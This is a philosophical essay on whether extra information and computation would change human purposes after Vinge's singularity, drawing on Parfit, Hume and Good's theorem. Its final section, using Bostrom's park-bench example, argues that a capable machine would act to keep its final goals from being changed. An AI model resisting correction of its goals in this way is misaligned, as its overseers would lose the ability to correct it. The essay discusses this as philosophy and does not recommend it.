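# Information, Computation and Human Purpose in the Singularity Debate

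## Vinge's singularity and the question about purpose

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which minds more intelligent than any human drive progress. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended" (Vinge, 1993). Much of the debate since then has been over whether such minds are possible, when they might come and how fast things would change afterwards. But Vinge also thought the new era would undo familiar ideas of the self and of good and evil, which raises a question that does not depend on timing: would people come to want different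 things if they simply had far more information and computing power?

The word "singularity" is a metaphor. In mathematics and general relativity, a singularity is a place where a smooth, simple model breaks down. In *Technological Singularity*, a second, slightly different version of the essay, Vinge (1993) called his singularity a point at which "our old models must be discarded". He later explained that he never meant that anything would become infinite. He did insist on superhuman intelligence, without which, he wrote, we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed."

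Vinge expected a break in history because machines would speed up the testing of possibilities. Natural selection tests a variation by producing the animal and letting it live or die. People can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Smarter minds could also work on making still smarter ones, so each step might come sooner than the last.

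That runaway was already a familiar idea. The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers treats this as the basic argument in *The Singularity*. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge accepted the mechanism but rejected the assumption of docility, writing that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

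Many people now use "singularity" for the explosion itself, as Chalmers notes. Vinge's sense is broader, because he saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up" and surpass us
- large networks that wake up together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Only the computer that wakes up is AI in the ordinary sense. On the other routes, people are part or all of the new mind, so asking about its goals partly means asking about theirs.

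All of these routes except biology depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast largely on the hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought machines with the raw power of a brain were ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short and the singularity might never come. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand summarised a later talk in which Vinge still said a singularity within a few decades was the most likely outcome.

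About four years of that range remain. In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin quipped in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away, which would put it well past 2030. A month later, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) laid out two possibilities: superintelligent agents arrive and AI takes over the economy, or AI radically transforms some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves others largely unaffected. He found the second "a bit more plausible" but added that no one can tell for sure. The transformation of mathematics is already under way. Quiggin's reasoning depends on whether demand for computation grows as fast as its price falls, which is a poor guide to what the machines will be able to do.

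The earliest use of "singularity" that Vinge knew of comes from a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In his memorial article *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled discussing accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quoted this and remarked that von Neumann was apparently thinking of normal progress. In the sentence just before it, which Vinge did not quote, von Neumann worries that civilisation may stop prizing abstract science because "the interests of humanity may change" and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The two remarks may come from different occasions, and Ulam offers no mechanism connecting them. Still, von Neumann's worry is about what people care for, which Good's argument leaves out.

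### Goals, facts and calculations

Suppose a man cooks dinner every Sunday for his grown-up children because he wants them round the table together. He wants this for its own sake, which makes it a final goal. Having the meat ready by one o'clock is an instrumental goal, which he wants because it helps bring them together. If the children asked for pizza, he would give up the roast without regret.

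Information is a fact or signal that changes what someone believes about the world. A man planning lunch gets information when his daughter texts to say she has stopped eating meat. Computation is working out what follows from what one already knows, in the head or on a machine. The man computes when he works out, from numbers he already has, that a two-kilo joint needing forty minutes a kilo and then twenty minutes to rest must go in the oven at 11:20 to be ready at one. The answer may still surprise him, so computation can also change a belief, but it does so without any report from outside.

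A purpose is a final goal, or a group of them, that organises a person's or a community's activity. The father's purpose is to keep the family close, and for its sake he shops on Saturdays, turns down weekend work and keeps a table too big for one person. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "final goals" and "purposes" interchangeably, which is fine for artificial agents. The narrower sense is worth keeping for people, since most of us want some things for their own sake, like the taste of coffee, that organise very little of what we do.

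Meaning is the sense that a life or an activity is worthwhile, and it depends on more than reaching goals. A father's children could visit every week and eat well, yet leave him feeling that the visits had become meaningless. Or the roast could burn, and he could still remember the afternoon fondly for years.

### What "by themselves" requires

A world with superhuman minds would surely change what people do, but it is harder to tell which part of that world would cause the change. To find out whether information or computation can change a purpose by itself, we have to hold everything else constant. We can imagine giving a person only true facts, or only correct calculations, while their temperament, capacity for feeling and circumstances stay the same. We then ask whether a final goal has changed or only a plan.

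The father adds a nut roast to the menu because of the text message, and he uses arithmetic to get the oven on in time. Neither changes his goal. For the test to give the opposite result, he would have to learn something about one of his children, for example, and then no longer want that child at the table, without any deeper goal of his explaining the change.

That last condition is awkward because someone who thinks final goals never respond to facts can nearly always propose a deeper goal after the event, such as that the father had really wanted the company of honest people all along. If this is always allowed, no fact could count against the view, and the view is empty. A fair version of the test would require some sign of the deeper goal in what the father did or said before the news arrived.

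The test rules out changes to the mind itself. A drug or an implant that dulled the father's attachment to his children would alter his goal without giving him any information. Vinge's most striking passages, about selves that could merge or be copied, concern changes of this kind. The test also rules out changes in circumstances. Imagine a machine that cooks a better dinner than the father can, so that the children come whether or not he cooks. His mind is unchanged and he still wants them there, but what he does on Saturdays and Sundays is no longer needed to bring them. In replies to critics in 1998, Vinge imagined a world in which any goal that humans can state and objectively measure is attainable, and asked, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" More computation might well bring about that world, but it would then have affected people's purposes by changing their situation, which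 differs from knowing or calculating more changing what a person wants.

The mind cannot be held completely fixed, because learning anything leaves a trace in the brain. Only the way the person responds to beliefs has to stay the same. A fact may have its effect only by being believed and thought about.

Vinge's 1993 essay blurs the line between informing people and changing them. He called the routes to superhuman intelligence through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and wrote that every improvement in our access to information is "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence. He thought a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. On this view, even a search engine changes the mind a little. But this settles too much by definition, because a high score earned with a computer shows that a person can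 find out and work out more, without showing whether they want anything different.

Vinge's distinction elsewhere in the essay between weak and strong superhumanity is more helpful. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running faster. Strong superhumanity is a mind that differs from ours in kind, and Vinge believed that thinking about it yields the best guesses about life after the singularity. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked. In the symposium version he added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. So by his own account, more computation in the same mind has limits, and the rewiring matters most. The example is about insight, though, and doesn't directly address goals. It may also understate what people could gain from a thousand extra years of thinking, since they can reflect on what they want in a way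 that dogs presumably cannot.

### Three positions

Vinge thought a singularity would change both goals and selves. He argued that a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and might end up feeling little kinship with the person it began as. He also thought our ideas of good and evil would not fit minds that lack clear boundaries, because those ideas assume separate, stable minds connected by narrow channels such as speech. But he believed that some notions of ethics would still apply, and that much of what we value, including knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

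On a rival view, information serves purposes but does not set them. The father can use facts and calculations to work out how to get his children round the table and how likely he is to succeed, but they cannot give him that goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes this view: with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, no amount of intelligence guarantees a particular set of aims. But the thesis is about which artificial minds are possible, and it could be true even if human beings regularly changed their final goals on learning certain things. Applying it to people therefore requires a further argument about people.

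Another view, from economics, is that when analysis becomes cheap, the things people need alongside it tend to become more valuable, including judgments about which outcomes are worth having. For example, if any kitchen could make any meal on request, a father would still have to decide whom he wants at the table and why it matters to him. People would then give more attention to values and meaning, whether or not their values changed. This assumes that machines will not supply these judgments as cheaply as they supply analysis, or that people would refuse to accept them from a machine.

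These views are compatible. Merged and enlarged minds might acquire new goals, while ordinary people might keep theirs however much they learned, and spend more time thinking about what they care for. The dispute is sharpest over unaltered people who come to know much more. Vinge allowed that some people might remain unaltered and hoped they would be treated well, but he gave no argument that learning more would change what they want.

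### The 1998 exchange

Five years after the essay, the economist Robin Hanson tried to get its claims properly examined. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that people rarely examined any one topic critically. He invited thirty-four people to comment, including Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Neither of them did, but thirteen others did, including Bostrom, the novelist David Brin and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge replied to each, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later published the debate in *The Transhumanist Reader* as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

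In his replies, Vinge reduced his claim to two points. He argued that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Neither point is about what people want, so one could accept both and still expect ordinary activities, such as a father cooking on Sunday, to continue.

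Vinge was used to hearing that human-equivalent machines were impossible, but these critics mostly disputed his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, and Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured unknowability, but he increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible. He conjectured that a superhuman might be much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, with vast amounts of processing below the surface and a decision-making part not much deeper than one of us. If superhuman minds turned out like that, an enormous increase in computation might leave the decider, and perhaps its aims, fairly recognisable.

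The exchange is more useful for its arguments than as evidence. Many participants were enthusiasts, and Vinge warned that his own scenarios did not form a consistent whole. He also suspected that he first became interested in the subject because he wanted reasoning about technology to lead to answers he needed emotionally.

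## Copying, merging and enlarging minds

Vinge's argument about the self starts from the best case he could imagine, in which people become their own successors and can live as long as the universe does. Even then, he thought, a mind of fixed capacity could not live for ever. After a few thousand years, he wrote, it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. He therefore expected long-lived minds to keep growing and to become less like the people they began as.

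Vinge gave no calculation for the few thousand years, so the figure is a guess. Counting possible states does not support it, because a mind with only 300 on-off settings has more of them than the observable universe has atoms, and so need not run out of new ones. He was presumably thinking of something like the way people end up telling the same stories. That seems a real risk for a father who has cooked fifty thousand Sunday lunches, but if he remembers only the last few hundred, the repetition need not bother him. Forgetting would also separate him from his earlier self, perhaps as thoroughly as growth would. So a very long life probably does weaken the connection between a person's earlier and later selves, whether or not the mind gets bigger.

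In his 1998 replies, Vinge wrote that he could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but that to live a million he would have to become something much greater. He raised no objection to this, observing only that the goal was "not quite what it might have seemed in the past." Here he came close to describing how merely thinking about an aim might change it. Someone who wants to live for ever usually wants to survive as himself, and he might lose interest on realising that whatever lasts will hardly be him. Or he might be happy to have such a successor, as Vinge apparently was.

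### Links fast enough to merge minds

Networks raise the same problem much sooner. People exchange thoughts through speech and writing, which are far slower than thinking. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many different rates, some of them much faster than speech or writing. They could then copy and merge pieces of ego, and a mind's self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem it was working on.

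This is why Vinge thought good and evil, as we understand them, would no longer apply. Suppose a woman promises to repay a loan and then merges with three other people. It isn't obvious who owes the money. Blame and consent raise similar problems, since both require us to be able to count the people involved and identify them later. Vinge suggested there might be rules for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them, but he didn't work any out.

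He thought that a direct link into the brain at even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims, and that at such low rates engineers might not have to choose the target neurons precisely, because people learn so flexibly. Tapping the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but it would take an enormous web of electrodes, placed with great precision. Adding a fast channel to the ones the brain already has would be harder still. Sticking a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it", he wrote, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos, in which the grid would be present while the brain was forming. A fast link therefore seems to need a differently built brain, which threatens the self in a way that a slow link's messages don't, since a person can believe or doubt them like any others.

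Vinge attached to his 1998 replies a short essay, written for a British science fiction convention in 1996, which makes this future less frightening. Bacteria swap genetic material directly, across a very wide range of types, so losers as well as winners can contribute to later solutions, unlike in the usual picture of evolution as a contest in which the losers die. He compared the whole bacterial kingdom to a library holding about four billion years of solutions. He also used business corporations as a model. They compete and some fail, but few of the participants die, and what the losers knew can be used elsewhere. Corporations also grow and shrink all the time, which bacteria don't. Vinge imagined a worldwide system of billions of nodes, many of superhuman power, in which very large minds form to work on some extremely complex problem and then break up into "smaller souls", some perhaps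 only human in size.

Both comparisons explain the survival of knowledge better than the survival of purposes. Bacteria have no final goals to lose. A company that buys another for its patents keeps them but may close down whatever the founders cared about. A merged mind might likewise keep everything its members knew and drop most of what they wanted. When Vinge listed the things we value that need never be lost, he named knowledge, memory and thought, but not aims.

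### Direct connections and overlapping chains

To assess Vinge's worry about growth, we need a way to measure how much of an earlier person is left in a later one. The philosopher Derek Parfit supplied one in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A direct psychological connection holds between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. It also holds when someone keeps the same belief or desire. Parfit called the holding of such connections "connectedness", which comes in degrees. Connectedness is strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. "Continuity", in his terms, requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

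Over long periods, psychological connectedness can fade while continuity remains. A woman of seventy may remember nothing of a particular week when she was seven, and she may have none of that girl's plans. But she remembers much of yesterday, and yesterday she remembered much of the day before, and so on in an unbroken chain back to childhood. Parfit thought connectedness was the more important relation. In a paper on the moral side of the question, Parfit (1973) concluded that a person's identity over time is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and that "in its nature it has degrees".

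Suppose that a person goes through a series of upgrades, each of which preserves 95 per cent of the existing direct connections. The chain from each version to the next never breaks, because every step is well above Parfit's threshold of a half, but the direct connections to the original dwindle. About 90 per cent of them remain after two upgrades (0.95 × 0.95), about 51 per cent after thirteen, about 49 per cent after fourteen and under 5 per cent after sixty.

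Multiplying the losses like this is a simplification, because it assumes that each upgrade removes a twentieth of the remaining original connections. If each one removed a different twentieth of the original total, none would remain after twenty upgrades. If every upgrade disturbed the same connections, such as those holding memories of the past month, sixty upgrades might do little more damage than one. The calculation also gives every connection the same weight, although a father's love for his children could survive the loss of 95 per cent of his connections or disappear with the loss of 1 per cent.

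Parfit had already described beings rather like Vinge's long-lived people. *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) describes an imaginary world of everlasting bodies whose memories, plans and characters last only for limited periods. Such beings could call themselves immortal, but Parfit thought they would do better to talk of successive selves. After a marked change of character or a great loss of memory, one of them would attribute past actions to an earlier self. Parfit thought we could talk about our own lives this way too. The example does not require anyone to become more intelligent.

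Vinge wrote that the later being would be everything the original was, "but vastly more". If so, unlike these beings, it would keep all of the original's memories and desires. By Parfit's measure it would be fully connected to the person it began as, which makes Vinge's worry harder to state. The proportions would change, however. The father's wish to have his children round the table would still be there among ten thousand other wishes, and it might matter very little or still come first. That depends on how the enlarged mind weighs its wishes, and Vinge gave no reason to expect one weighting rather than another.

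### Whether a copy is the same person

Copying raises a different problem, since nothing has to be lost. Parfit imagined a scanner on Earth that records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body, while a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. In another version, the scanner leaves him alive but fatally damages his heart, and he talks to his replica by video during his last days. They are plainly two people, because the replica feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. Parfit nevertheless held that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them.

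The philosopher Bernard Williams denied that copying a mind could preserve the person. One of his arguments, which Parfit discusses in *Personal Identity*, imagines a man alive today who is psychologically continuous with Guy Fawkes, who died in 1606. The same could be true of two men at once, and they could not both be Fawkes, since they are not each other. Williams concluded that we should not call even one such man Fawkes, because our grounds would be no better than with two, and that a person's identity requires the same body. Parfit agreed that we could not call both men Fawkes. But he thought that identity matters to us only because it normally comes with psychological continuity, which each man would have in full. On his view, being continued by either man would be as good for Fawkes as ordinary survival.

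Someone could accept Parfit's reasoning and still refuse to step into the scanner. Williams's other argument explains some of this reluctance. In it, a surgeon tells a patient that he will suffer severe pain, and that during the pain the surgeon will erase his memories, give him false memories of Napoleon's life, and finally give him Napoleon's character. The patient has no reason to expect these changes to stop the pain, and he still dreads it as his own. It seems, then, that a person stays with his living brain, however much his mind changes.

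Parfit answered with a range of imaginary operations. In each one, scientists replace a few more of a man's cells than in the last, until at the far end they destroy him and build a replica of Greta Garbo at thirty. He clearly survives at the near end and not at the far end, yet it is hard to believe that a few cells in the middle could make the difference. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases the question "Will it be me?" has no answer, and that someone who knew how many connections would hold would know everything there was to know. The argument makes a sharp boundary implausible, but Parfit admitted that his conclusion is very hard to believe when the resulting person is going to be in agony, and it does little to ease the patient's dread.

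If Parfit is right, ethics might survive merging better than Vinge expected. In the 1971 paper, Parfit sketched versions of promising and responsibility that do not require the same person to exist throughout. The merged mind could then inherit the woman's debt because it inherited her intention to pay. Parfit also concluded, more radically, that moral theory should stop treating the separateness of persons as important. Steuwer (2020) examines this conclusion in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* and doubts that it follows from Parfit's view of survival. People who were still separate could go on having separate claims, even if others had merged.

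### Whether people could understand such minds

In the exchange that Hanson organised in 1998, Alexander Chislenko agreed with Vinge that rapid change would feel threatening. He said that changing something beyond recognition, even by improving it, looks much like destroying it, and he called such change "death forward". He considered this a subjective problem with a subjective solution, which was to drop the idea of a static identity and "think of yourself as a process". He thought the future might belong to chains of systems that create one another to serve a sequence of purposes. His advice may well make change less frightening, but it doesn't help predict those purposes, because the same process could start with the purpose of raising children and end with only that of forecasting the weather.

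Hanson objected mainly to the idea that an "opaque wall" lies across the future. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have language, which can express an enormous range of claims. He wrote that even some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail. Groups of people already understand things that none of their members do. Hanson therefore expected our view of the future to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities".

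This makes complete unknowability unlikely, but an explanation that is possible in principle might still take longer than a lifetime to follow. Vinge's remaining doubts were also partly about identity. In the email discussion, he compared the coming change to an embryo's growth into a child. He granted that you could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the description hardly seems to fit.

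Vinge nevertheless made some concessions. He had come to find it plausible that the deciding part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person. The self-aware part would then be a small part of the whole, which he pointed out is probably already true of humans. Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to timing. Many people would accept that our descendants in a billion years might be very hard to imagine, but Vinge thought this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

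The question about purpose depends more on whether we could understand a mind's aims than on whether we could follow its methods. A patient who can't follow his surgeon's reasoning can still know that she is trying to save his life. If Hanson is right, an enlarged mind could probably tell us what it wanted, but we might not see why anyone would want it.

Damien Sullivan, another participant, argued that much of what Vinge anticipated had already happened. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747. Companies in Silicon Valley formed, dissolved and recombined, and thirty years earlier a huge organisation had formed to send people to the Moon and then mostly disbanded. He wrote that a chief executive already makes decisions that rest on superhuman amounts of earlier processing. Sullivan granted that direct links between brains would be revolutionary for individuals,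 but he expected little change above that level, where an economist might notice only a modest rise in national output.

Firms and markets show that people can belong to a system far more capable than themselves and keep their own aims. An engineer may spend the week designing one bracket for an airliner and still cook for his children on Sunday. But firms connect people through speech, documents and money, which are slow links in Vinge's terms. We can't infer from them what would happen to the engineer's aims if his mind merged with his colleagues'.

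### A different self with the same goals

The self can change without its goals changing. Parfit's replica is a different person from the dying man on Earth, but he has the same aims. He loves the same woman, will help to bring up the same children, and will finish the dying man's book, since he has all the drafts and the same intentions. Goals can also change while the self stays the same. If Williams is right about the patient who acquires Napoleon's character, the patient survives with a new set of ambitions.

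Copying does not settle a conflict between goals. In a footnote to *Personal Identity*, Parfit considers a man torn between duty and desire who is about to divide into two people. The man might plan for one of them to do his duty while the other does as he likes, but the one assigned the duty would be just as torn as the man had been.

Some goals would put a person in conflict with his own copy. If a machine copied the father, both men would want to sit at the head of the table with the children, but only one could. They would be rivals because they shared a goal, in the sense that each would describe it in the same words. Copying would have changed their situation without giving either man new values. If their aims diverged over the next ten years, it would probably be because they had lived different lives.

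Merging is more likely to change goals. Parfit imagined two people whose bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. If one likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the resulting person can have both tastes and make both trips. But suppose one hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative. The new person would be indifferent to red hair and would be a floating voter. Opposed desires of equal strength cancel out, and if one is stronger, it survives in a weaker form. People could avoid much of this by choosing compatible partners, and Parfit suggested trial fusions.

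The two voters' political commitments disappeared without anyone learning anything about either party. The operation changed their goals by rebuilding their minds, so the case can't show that information would have done the same. Vinge didn't think speed alone would change people's goals either. He wrote in the email discussion that people who moved their minds into computers and only ran them faster would not become much greater within themselves. Bostrom went further in his 1998 comment and denied that a superintelligence would change its most fundamental values at all.

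One part of Parfit's argument does not depend on any operation, however. He thought that a false belief about personal identity strengthens our egoism, our fear of distant death and our regret that so much of life has gone by. He expected these feelings to weaken if we gave up the belief. An argument would then have changed what people care about without otherwise altering their minds. Parfit offered this as a hope, without evidence that it happens, and he worried that the same reasoning might also weaken our love for particular people. Someone who thinks that final goals never respond to beliefs could reply that these feelings rested on a factual mistake, and that correcting it would leave a person's deeper wishes unchanged.

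## Why better information can leave goals unchanged

Parfit's hope that an argument might weaken our egoism conflicts with an old and influential view. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can't oppose a desire. If he was right, information and computation can help people pursue their purposes but can't determine what those purposes are.

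### Hume on reason and desire

Hume divided reasoning into demonstration, in which we work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and what he called probability, in which we learn from experience what causes what. Demonstration corresponds fairly closely to computation and probability to information, so his argument covers both. His example of demonstration was a merchant adding up his accounts with someone. The merchant wants the total because he wants to pay his debt and go to market, and the arithmetic doesn't make him want to do either.

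Hume thought that learning about causes works in much the same way. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, we feel drawn to it or averse to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever we find is connected with it. But if we care about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that they are connected won't move us to act. A man with no interest in gardens can learn that lime turns hydrangeas pink without wanting to buy any.

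Hume, who called reason "the slave of the passions", had another argument, about what desires are. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but he thought a passion represents nothing. He said his anger no more referred to another object than his thirst or his height did. Since no fact can contradict a passion, he concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

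This second argument establishes less than it seems to, because news might end a desire without contradicting it, just as a fire alarm can end a diner's appetite. Hume needs his first argument to explain why some other desire, such as the diner's wish not to burn, must be at work when this happens.

Hume allowed that a correction can remove a passion when we hope for or fear something that doesn't exist, or when we choose means that won't bring about what we want. He wrote that he might long for a fruit because he thought it delicious, but the longing would stop once someone convinced him it wasn't. His taste for delicious things would stay the same. Hume claimed that passions give way to such corrections "without any opposition", but that is too optimistic, because many people who accept that flying is safe are still afraid to fly.

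Hume also offered an explanation for why reason so often seems to move us. He thought that some desires are so calm that we hardly feel them, and so we mistake them for reasoning. His examples include the love of life and kindness to children. A father who turns down weekend work to cook for his family may think he is just being sensible, but on Hume's account an instinct is guiding him. Hume admitted, though, that we know calm passions more by their effects than by feeling them, so he could always propose one after a person has acted. Kantians, who hold that reason can set ends of its own, might object that he has merely relabeled reason as a calm passion.

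### Good's theorem

Modern decision theory keeps Hume's division between belief and desire. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the version that the statistician L. J. Savage published in 1954. Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet certain coherence conditions, we can represent them with a probability for each way the world might be and a utility for each outcome. She prefers the act with the highest expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. When she learns something, she replaces her old probabilities with the ones she had already assigned on the condition that it was true. This procedure does not change her utilities.

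In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should base a bet on more evidence rather than less. Suppose we might bet on a horse called Eclipse. It has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything else we know as well. The question arises because, on the theory Ayer was criticising, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence.

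I. J. Good, who had described the intelligence explosion two years earlier, answered in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He proved that free information never lowers expected utility for an agent of Savage's kind. Frank Ramsey had already proved something similar in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Savage also had his own proof.

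One of Hosiasson's examples shows why the theorem holds. A photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which he can do only in fine weather. Suppose the trip is worth 10 to him in fine weather and nothing in rain, a day in his darkroom is worth 6 either way, and there is a 50% chance of rain.

| | Fine weather | Rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
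| Travel | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay at home | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Get a perfect forecast, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Without a forecast, he stays at home and gets 6. With a perfect one, he travels when it will be fine and stays at home when it will rain, so he expects 8. The forecast changes what he does half the time, but it never changes what he wants.

A less reliable forecast helps less. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the trip is worth 8 on average after a forecast of sun, and he expects 7 overall. If it is right only 55 per cent of the time, he will stay at home whatever it predicts, so it neither helps nor harms him.

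The general proof uses the same idea. For each act *j* and each possible result *k* of the observation, let f(*j*, *k*) be the probability of *k* multiplied by the expected utility of *j* once the agent knows *k*. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(*j*, *k*)

The agent picks the best act for each result on the left side, but must pick a single act for all results on the right. In the photographer's case, travelling contributes 5 if the forecast is fine and 0 if it is wet, while staying contributes 3 either way. The left side is 5 + 3 = 8, and the right side is 6, the larger of 5 + 0 and 3 + 3. The left side can never be smaller, because someone who learns the result can still choose the act she would have chosen without knowing it.

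Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this with setting taxes. If a government wants to maximise total income after tax, it will do at least as well by picking the best of several tax systems for each American state as by imposing one system on them all, because it could always pick the same one everywhere. The comparison also shows why the aim must be the same throughout. If Alabama were maximising income and Alaska were minimising it, adding up their results wouldn't tell us which arrangement was better.

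### What the proof takes for granted

The photographer's utilities are the same before and after he hears the forecast. Good's proof depends on this. Schwarz explicitly assumes in his reconstruction of the proof, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, that a person's basic desires don't change.

Suppose the photographer can get the forecast only by ringing his brother-in-law, who has spent years urging him to give up photography and sell insurance. He thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this time his brother-in-law will change what he wants. Judging by what he wants now, he rates the life that would follow at −10. The expected utility of ringing is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−10) = 2.6, which is less than the 6 he can have by staying at home without the forecast, so he shouldn't ring. Even a one-in-nine chance of conversion would cancel the benefit of the forecast.

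This calculation uses his present goals to value a future in which he has others. As a contented insurance salesman he might rate his new life at 10, and if he used that number now, he would get 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.6 and decide to telephone. Decision theorists normally use the goals a person has at the time of choosing, but Good's proof doesn't justify that choice, because it assumes that goals stay fixed. Citing the theorem as evidence that information leaves goals unchanged would therefore be circular.

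Someone may also refuse free information without fearing that it would change her goals. Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense, so she has good reason not to find out who the villain is. If she did, she would choose the biography and enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed the novel. She wants suspense whether or not she finds out. A defender of the theorem could reply that the information wasn't really free, because it took away the option of reading the novel in ignorance.

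Ahmed and Salow give a stranger example. A clock without markings has one hand, which can point in any of sixty directions, numbered from 0 to 59. A woman who looks at it can tell the direction only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she wrongly thinks the number is probably even. If the true number is even, she will think it is probably odd. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that pays a dollar if it wins. After looking, she will buy the losing bet every time. She can work this out in advance, so she does better not to look.

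The obvious objection is that a woman who knows she has seen "52, 53 or 54" can infer that the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that she can't tell exactly which evidence her blurred glance has given her. They accept that this is contentious, but they need only show that the theorem depends on an assumption that is less obvious than it seemed. If they are right, even someone with steady goals can sometimes have reason to avoid free information.

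### Why a machine might protect its goals

In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He saw nothing implausible about such a mind, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it. He was arguing against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being will rebel and take up some worthier goal. The bench-maker could know everything about music and human happiness, and use that knowledge only when it helped it make more benches.

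Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in the same exchange. He admitted that he couldn't work out the ultimate good himself, but he thought superintelligent minds would be better at working it out and more likely to be influenced by it. He recognised that this assumed moral questions have true answers, and that if they don't, he could be "suicidally wrong". He later abandoned this position. Even if moral questions have true answers, a mind might know them and not care. Hume described this gap between belief and desire.

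The bench-maker illustrates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* likens the thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but notes that Bostrom's thesis is narrower. We can ask what an agent ultimately aims for without first settling whether that aim is moral. The thesis also doesn't cover which goals are likely or how hard it would be to build a machine with a particular goal.

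A critic might say that an intelligent enough machine would eventually see that benches aren't worth a universe. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that Bostrom replies to such criticism by saying that a machine's final goals might be stable and overwhelming, so that everything else it does serves them. This answers a critic who says that no such machine could exist, but it doesn't show that intelligent machines in general would be like that, because it assumes the goals are stable.

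A capable machine would, however, arguably try to keep its goals stable. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make benches considers changing that goal to making lampposts. It can predict that it would then make few benches, which is a bad result by its current goal. It would be satisfied with the lampposts after the change, but that doesn't count in the change's favor, because its current goal is to make benches and it has no separate goal of being satisfied. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom includes preserving one's final goals among the instrumental goals that agents with very different final goals would share.

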